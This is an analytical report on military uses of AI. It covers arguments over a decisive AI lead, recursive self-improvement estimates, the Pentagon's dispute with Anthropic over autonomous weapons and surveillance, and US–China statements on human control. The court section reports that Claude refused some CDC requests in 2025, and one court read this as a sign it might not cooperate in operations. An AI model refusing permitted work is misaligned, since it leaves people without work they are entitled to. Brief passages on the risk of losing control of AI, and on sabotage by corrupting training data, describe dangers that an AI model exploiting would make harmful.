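Early access therefore probably helps defence in countries that have both the model and the staff to act on what it finds. States that have neither benefit from some of the fixes, but they face the greatest danger when a comparable open-weight model appears. A leading state could reduce this danger by sharing fixes and technical help with them, though it would have to give up some opportunities to spy on them.

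Armed forces may resemble the vulnerable group despite their large budgets. Ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, and a navy can't take a warship's systems offline during a war. Commanders may also choose to delay updates, as an American captain did with a software update while fighting the Houthis. So even a navy with the best model for finding flaws could sail with flaws that the model found months earlier.

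## Proposals that treat a lead in AI as decisive

The leads described so far have brought armed forces limited gains, such as faster targeting or a few months' head start in repairing software. But some writers argue that the first state to build much more capable AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, even those with nuclear weapons.

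The best-known version of this argument is "The Free World Must Prevail" in *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It concerns superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that far exceeds humans. The Trump administration uses the term more broadly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Supporters of what it calls the extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress but think people will lose control of the AI. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state overpower the rest. The paper sorts published statements rather than polling experts, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

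The dominance argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader's advantage over its rivals therefore grows.
3. The leader can turn better AI into new weapons or a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces.
4. Rivals can't copy the AI, or attack it, in time.

All four claims have to be true for the conclusion to hold. Someone who gives each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 24 percent chance, which would still be alarming.

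### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies use their own models for research, and their figures suggest a large effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite several:

- Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold.
- Favaro and Clark, who work at Anthropic, report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
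- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster the models improve as a result, since more code isn't necessarily better research. OpenAI's share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent now. METR, which evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, surveyed technical workers, who reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

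Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could accelerate even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires that:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. They put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last at about 6.5, so the middle factor would have to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on Epoch's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

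Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched is 9 percent. That makes the product about 0.6, so progress would gradually slow without more people and chips. They add that the effect has been getting stronger and that self-sustaining acceleration could come soon.

The result is sensitive to uncertain inputs. Another estimate cited in the paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number raises the first factor to 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) and the product to about 1.2, which is above the threshold. The paper is therefore better evidence that the loop is fairly close to sustaining itself than that it is safely below the threshold.

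Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration soon after it starts. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments, so AI researchers could run out of chips to test their ideas on. Or AI may improve only part of the process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI removes nearly all of one step's cost, overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising.

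The paper's most important distinction for armed forces is between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check the result, but improve little at tasks such as detecting submarines, where data is scarce. AI research could then speed up while military research hardly changed.

### How a lead could grow

If both sides' AI doubles in ability every four months and the follower trails by four months, the leader's AI stays twice as capable as the follower's.

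If the leader's doubling time falls to three months and the follower's stays at four, the leader doubles four times a year and the follower three times. The ratio is 4 after one year and 8 after two, or 2^(1 + t/12) after t months. The model lag grows from four months to eight after one year and twelve after two.

But the follower may speed up too. If it reaches the same level four months later and its doubling time also falls to three months, the ratio settles at about 2.5 (2^(4/3)). The ratio keeps growing only if something, such as a shortage of chips, prevents the follower from repeating what the leader did.

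These ratios depend on the unit used to measure AI ability. A model with 155 points on Epoch's index scores about 3 percent higher than one with 150, but Cunningham and colleagues convert the index into ability with an exponential function, which makes the same model about 148 times as capable. Neither figure measures military power, which also depends on missiles, trained crews and the time a headquarters needs to adopt the model. In the Iran campaign, the targeting system could reportedly process far more targets than American forces struck, so doubling its ability would probably have changed little.

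A small improvement could still matter a great deal if it made a new weapon possible. Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 without being able to dominate one at level 29. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.)

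### From better AI to a disarmed rival

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the one-sided result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including in guided bombs, stealth aircraft and sensors.

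Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, while a lead of four months would be worth only a little over three years. He also thinks that a few months could be decisive during a very rapid acceleration, but that conclusion depends heavily on the first two premises.

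The coalition also had weapons already built and people trained to use them. A state with a better design still has to test and manufacture it, and earlier technologies often took decades to change armed forces. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories and weapons, so his argument requires fast progress in robotics as well as software. Pruet and colleagues say the main open questions include when and how AI will speed up militarily important science. None of the security experts they interviewed was confident of predicting the outcome.

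The most important difference between Iraq and a rivalry between the United States and China is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and cheap interceptors could stop the remaining missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish AI-enabled weapons that give wide superiority but leave nuclear deterrence intact from those that remove deterrence, and only the second kind would be fully decisive.

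An attack meant to disable a nuclear force has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each one. On average four would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is under 2 percent. If missile defences stop 95 percent of the survivors, there is still an 18 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation against the real force. A leader might accept such odds in desperation, but would be very unlikely to accept them in the belief that AI had made it possible to win with few losses.

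### Whether rivals can catch up in time

Aschenbrenner thinks rivals could copy American AI. He writes that the key algorithmic secrets could be explained in a one-hour call, and he expects China to steal them, or the finished model, unless American companies greatly improve their security. But he claims that the United States could make its lead last.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this will happen soon. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. If a rival stole the weights, the ratio in the example would return to 1, at least until the leader's next model. Rivals can also distil a model without breaking in.

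The leading state could also lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rapid acceleration makes this more likely, because people have less time to test each new system. A state that can't control its most powerful AI doesn't have a strategic advantage, even if that AI is far more advanced than its rivals' systems.

### Racing to win

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, preferably about two years ahead. They could then use part of the lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a dangerous point. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules against proliferation.

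The present lead is much shorter than two years, since most measurements put China only four to eight months behind. Aschenbrenner himself says that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Abiri argues that a government which drops safety rules to gain speed gives up something lasting for an advantage that disappears within months.

Racing may also persuade the rival to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the choice with payoffs, starting from how supporters of racing see it. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of risks such as loss of control and nuclear war, and the payoff of racing alone, because the lead might not be decisive.

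| What happens | Payoff to a state, as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that this is no longer true after their corrections, but the corrections only make racing and holding back equally good if the rival holds back (3 against 3). If the rival races, racing is still better (1 against 0). Their case therefore depends on one side's restraint making the other less likely to race.

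Suppose a rival is 90 percent likely to race against a state that races. Holding back then gives a better average result only if it reduces that likelihood to below 60 percent with the corrected payoffs, or below about 27 percent with the original ones. These thresholds are illustrative, since the payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes, but a government that believes a lead is decisive needs much more confidence that its rival will hold back than one that doesn't.

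Supporters of racing reply that no American government could have that confidence, because China will compete once its leaders understand the stakes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no good public evidence that China was racing to AGI. That finding is more than a year old, and it is weak evidence about secret programmes or what China would do later.

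Armed forces would gain little from winning the AI race unless they adopted the technology quickly. If Aschenbrenner is right, the most useful preparations are secure computing, weapons laboratories, test ranges and factories that can quickly produce a new design. Giving every office a chatbot would help mainly because the organisation would learn to adopt the next model faster.

### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

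In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang accept that a lead in AI could become decisive but conclude that rivals would never allow it. They expect states to sabotage any project that seeks dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

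"Superintelligence Strategy" gives an example of an escalation ladder that starts with spying on AI developers. A state could then secretly degrade a training run, for instance by corrupting the data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that bombing would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre for protection could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still reach it during construction.

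To keep the standoff stable, states would make their red lines clear, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. Without inspections, a rival would struggle to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see two weaknesses in relying on sabotage. Companies may defend their networks so well that cyberattacks fail and only missiles would work, and a government could then bomb the wrong site on mistaken intelligence. Sabotage also doesn't stop algorithms from improving. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. Such a project would be much easier to hide or to divide among several sites.

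Horowitz doubts that sabotage would be easy even now. He told Schneider that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was very hard to carry out, and that hitting one data centre would not stop a country's AI work. A site that everyone considered decisive would also be the best protected.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to buy time and give states a reason to accept inspections, since a country that shows its rivals what it is doing has less sabotage to fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that a race carries its own risk of nuclear escalation, and they can't say which risk is greater.

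This proposal allows ordinary military adoption to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command. The difficult cases are systems for tracking submarines or missile launchers, because a state might adopt them for defence while its rival saw them as preparation for a first strike. Cyber units would become more important, since they would have to threaten the rival's data centres and protect those of their own state.

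### Cooperating to avoid a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer international agreements. States could require safety tests, share methods for keeping AI under control, or agree not to build AGI until the risks are lower. These measures don't all require a halt, and rivals could begin with research that helps both sides, such as work on preventing terrorists from misusing AI.

Aschenbrenner objects that a cheater would gain too much. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a few hundred secret ones would have changed little. In a world without nuclear weapons, a few hundred would give a cheater enormous power. He thinks AI resembles the second case, because a lead of a few months gained by a secret programme could be decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want some of the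 capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that a treaty nobody can verify would fail.

The reply to Aschenbrenner's objection is that inspections and penalties can make cheating less attractive, and that Cold War rivals did cooperate. The argument is more convincing for inspections than for penalties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But the objection is also weaker if a lead of a few months is not decisive, because a cheater would then gain much less.

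If rival states cooperated, their armies could still adopt models quickly for logistics or software repair, since neither use threatens the other side's survival. But they would have reason to hold back on systems that could disable nuclear forces, or at least to discuss them with each other before fielding them.

### How belief in a decisive lead can provoke an attack

A lead in AI can cause a war if the government that is behind believes the lead will soon be decisive, whether or not it will be. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Aschenbrenner himself expects governments to have strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival's lead becomes permanent.

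A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that a government assigns to being dominated if it does nothing, D the harm that this would cause, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile if:

s × p × D > W

If a missile strike has a 50 percent chance of success and would do the government 30 percent as much harm as being dominated, the government would attack only if it put p, the chance that its rival will dominate it if it doesn't act, above 60 percent. Covert sabotage might have only a 20 percent chance of success but do only 2 percent as much harm as being dominated, so a p above 10 percent would be enough. The rival's actual progress affects the decision only through what the government believes about it.

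Horowitz thinks a surprise attack over AGI is very unlikely. He told Schneider that the attacker would have to believe that AGI is a finish line with a sudden jump in power, that coming second is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when. A government with even slight doubts would probably wait and try to catch up, especially against a nuclear power. If it gave each belief an independent 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be 12.5 percent, which in this example is too low for a missile strike but high enough for sabotage. Schneider suggests a similar outcome, with assassinations and hacking like those in the conflict between Israel and Iran.

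What leaders say about AI can therefore make an attack more likely. When President Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", he may be trying to win support at home, but Chinese officials could take it as evidence that Washington intends to use a lead against them. Secrecy can have the same effect, because a government that can't see a rival's progress may assume the worst. A promise not to use AI for domination would reassure that government only if it could verify that the promise was being kept.

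## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration banned the company's products. The dispute is a useful test of whether one side loses a military advantage by observing limits that its rivals don't. So far the ban has probably harmed the United States more than the limits did. But the Pentagon mainly worried that a supplier might withhold something commanders had come to depend on in a future war.

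### The two uses Anthropic refused

The most detailed public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out these two uses, but the Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

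The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, which had filled 25 pages, according to a New York Times report retold by Hindustan Times. The company allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

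Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a lethal weapon without human control, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain separate records of where people travel, what they buy and what they post online, and a model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. Better models could eventually remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

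Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, objected that the terms would constrain the armed forces more than the law does. He also said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception, but a commander under missile attack couldn't wait for an answer. Defence Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

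Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude and can't alter or switch off a model after delivering it. This weakens the claim that the company had a veto over operations. It also means the limits protected people only as long as the Pentagon honoured the contract.

### The ban and the two court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

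Amodei refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, but gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The campaign against Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon was still using Claude to help select targets.

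On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended one designation and the presidential order on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

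The two courts later reached opposite conclusions. The table's account of the Washington ruling draws on two law firm publications, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
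| Which law applies? | A procurement law on sabotage by adversaries | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No, a reasonable concern about reliability is enough |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new model first | Yes, because it trains the model and could supply updates |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
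| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The rulings on hostility apply different laws, so they don't directly contradict each other. The judges disagree more fundamentally about motive. Lin pointed out that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Washington majority saw an ordinary dispute over contract terms. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

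The judges also weighed Claude's past refusals differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. The Washington majority treated such refusals as evidence that Claude might not cooperate during a military operation, when lives could depend on it. Neither court decided whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

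### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers for its most secret networks on 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, but it still had trouble removing Claude. A March memo had given the department 180 days, until 1 September, to do so. In mid-July the Air Force told several large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by the same date, but about a month later the Pentagon told them they did not have to do so immediately. The New York Times is the main source for this reversal, and Hindustan Times' account of its report doesn't give a reason. Steptoe separately confirms that the Pentagon had told some contractors to remove the products.

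The ban's legal status was also unsettled late in the year. Steptoe notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

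Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude, he said it was not using it for "war activities", which does not rule out other uses, such as the National Security Agency's tests of Mythos. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The only remaining limits mentioned in the court record are on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, so he may have been describing older terms or reading the current ones broadly.

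### What American policy requires

Even without Anthropic's limits, a commander could not simply have put Claude in charge of a weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". That doesn't always include approving each target, but a commander has to exercise some judgment, for example by choosing the area, the kind of target and the time limit before letting the weapon search.

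The 2023 version of the directive also requires realistic testing. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it if there is an urgent military need.

These rules partly meet Anthropic's concern about reliability, but a defence secretary can change them without asking Congress. President Trump's June memorandum required an updated directive by 3 September. If an update loosens the rules, a contract for "all lawful uses" automatically permits more. A contract tied to the 2023 text would avoid this problem but would give a supplier influence over future policy, which is what the Pentagon objected to.

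In September the Pentagon also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command doesn't by itself change what the directive requires, but it could speed up adoption. Officers whose main job is autonomous warfare are less likely to treat it as support for other kinds of warfare, the way the Royal Navy treated aircraft. They will also probably want suppliers that don't restrict the use of their products for it.

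Congress could make a limit on autonomous weapons more permanent by passing it into law, and bills on human responsibility are pending. A statute would apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used. It would also answer the objection that a private company is making military policy, since elected representatives would have set the limit. The law could prevent weapons from choosing their own targets by requiring a person to approve each one, but not by only making a named commander responsible for an attack.

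### Owning the system around the model

In Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, the proposed solution is for the armed force to own everything around the model. The paper promotes its authors' own framework, keeps the technical details secret and reports no experiments, but the basic idea is simple. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an enemy radar has moved:

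1. Software owned by the armed force records where each image and report came from and how reliable it is.
2. A router sends the question to one of several models, which all return answers in the same format.
3. The force's own rules check the answer. One rule might reject any conclusion that relies on images more than a week old.
4. An authorised person decides whether to act on it.
5. A log records the model version, the question, the rules applied and the person's decision.

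The router sends questions to another model if a supplier withdraws its own, and the force returns to the old version if a new one performs badly. A router would have helped in the spring of 2026, when the Pentagon had banned Claude but still needed it for Maven. It lowers R, the delay in months from withdrawing a model, in the earlier formula for adoption delay.

The arrangement would take a lot of work to maintain because a replacement is useful only if someone has tested it. Suppose eight suppliers each release four versions a year, and a team needs 15 working days to test one, as in the earlier example. Testing every version would take one team 480 working days, nearly two years' worth, so the Pentagon would need two teams. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Kane and Chaudhry's complaint about the shortage of evaluation staff.

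Replaceable models would solve the supply problem but not settle whether the military should use AI in the disputed ways. Owning the router doesn't give the Pentagon the right to break a supplier's contract terms. If another supplier has no such terms, the Pentagon can use its model instead, and the officials who write the rules in step 3 then decide whether to allow the disputed uses.

Wei and Shu say that a model's output should never directly trigger an attack. Their design therefore includes a limit much like Anthropic's on autonomous weapons, but the armed force controls it and could remove it. They propose no rule against mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. The log could reveal such surveillance, but only if a court or an independent inspector had access to it.

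### Restraint by one company among eight

A company's refusal can stop a government only if every other capable supplier refuses too. A sole supplier that is 90 percent likely to refuse has a 90 percent chance of stopping the government. With eight suppliers that decide independently and are each 90 percent likely to refuse, the chance that all of them refuse is 43 percent (0.9⁸). If each is 50 percent likely to refuse, that chance is less than half a percent.

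Companies influence one another's decisions. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in support of Anthropic, which suggests that some of its competitors' staff share its concerns. But the ban also showed other companies what a refusal could cost. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin's injunction limited the damage, and Anthropic went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived until a court ruled.

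In October, 17 former national security officials warned that companies would avoid adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Thayer (2026) takes the opposite view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful military uses. His argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to forbid every military contractor to do business with Anthropic, as Hegseth first did.

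Anthropic's limits seem to have done the United States little harm so far. The ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not obviously affect a war with China. Small drones use narrower software that Anthropic's terms don't affect, and Claude helped to select targets in Iran while both limits were still in its terms. But excluding Anthropic takes away one of the best models for planning and possibly the best for finding software flaws.

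This could change if frontier models became good enough to direct weapons that have lost contact with their operators. A country whose suppliers all refused this use would then be at a disadvantage against one whose suppliers allowed it, particularly where jamming makes human approval impossible. The United States has eight suppliers, so one company's refusal is unlikely to put it in that position. Anthropic's refusal has brought the question before the courts and the public, but it can't keep AI out of autonomous weapons. A statute could keep AI out of those used by the American armed forces, though it would not bind China's.

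## American and Chinese statements on human control, 2024 to 2026

Limiting both countries' armed forces would require an agreement between them. American and Chinese leaders have endorsed human control of AI several times since November 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold talks and set up an alert channel. But the use of nuclear weapons is the only military decision that both governments have said in writing should remain under human control. The only public source for a much broader promise, made in Shenzhen in November 2026, is an American official's account.

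### What the two governments announced

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary made the same point.

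The United States gave up nothing by agreeing, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a person in the loop, including in the steps that inform the president's decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. An early-warning system could use AI to judge whether missiles are coming, and a headquarters could ask a model how to respond. Both countries would still be complying with the statement as long as a president gave the order. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI in these supporting roles can raise the risk of escalation even when people keep the final decision.

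During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate texts, which match in substance. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's State Council still called it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

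Xi told Trump during the visit that the two countries should maintain human control over AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Trump was more guarded, telling reporters that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, but most independent measurements put it at four to eight months.

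Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue in more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say that China had agreed to this. A report on the speech by Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentioned the dialogue but not the exchange of practices (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). This is only slight evidence that Beijing was less interested, because news reports leave out many things.

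Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. The next day, Bessent claimed in a CNBC interview that the leaders had agreed on a rule on military AI.

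Neither government put that rule in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News lists no defence minister among the officials who accompanied Trump and Xi to their meeting, so the ministers who would have to carry out a rule on military AI were apparently absent.

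Trump's remarks were vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. On 20 November he announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

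| Date | Promise | Who put it in writing | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | AI in early warning and in advice to leaders |
| 25–26 September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident |
| 10 November 2026 | An exchange of practices for testing and human judgment | Bessent, in prepared remarks | Whether China has agreed |
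| 19 November 2026 | AI always stays under human control | China, reporting Xi's words | Whether this covers weapons |
| 20 November 2026 | People take part in military decisions | Neither government | What "involved" and "major" mean |

### "Any military decisions" and "major military actions"

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* leads with the broader statement about any military decisions, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg article, leads with the narrower one about major actions.

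The difference matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a drone loses contact with its operator and picks a truck to attack. A rule about "any military decisions" forbids this, but a rule about "major military actions" probably allows it, since destroying one truck is hardly major. If a thousand drones each attack one truck, whether the second rule applies depends on whether one counts the attacks separately or together. The first rule also covers trivial matters such as rerouting fuel deliveries, which is a military decision of a kind. Few armies would want an officer to approve every such change made by software.

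"Involved" is just as uncertain. If it only means that a person started the operation, almost any autonomous weapon would comply.

Bessent probably meant the narrow version, because the broad one would conflict with the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and its plans for future ones. The administration would presumably have announced any intention to abandon those rules and plans. Beijing's position is less clear, since Xi's general formula is compatible with both versions.

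### The danger of accidental war

The dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. The main argument for such measures is that a war neither government wanted would hurt both, even if one had better AI.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system warned of five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. If software had passed the warning on automatically, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Human judgment can also fail, as it did in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes misread correct data from their own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board.

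Both governments have reason to worry that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation. China warned of this in a 2021 position paper, and in 2026 American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He also said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war, which makes it hard to know which limits matter most.

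### Language models in simulated crises
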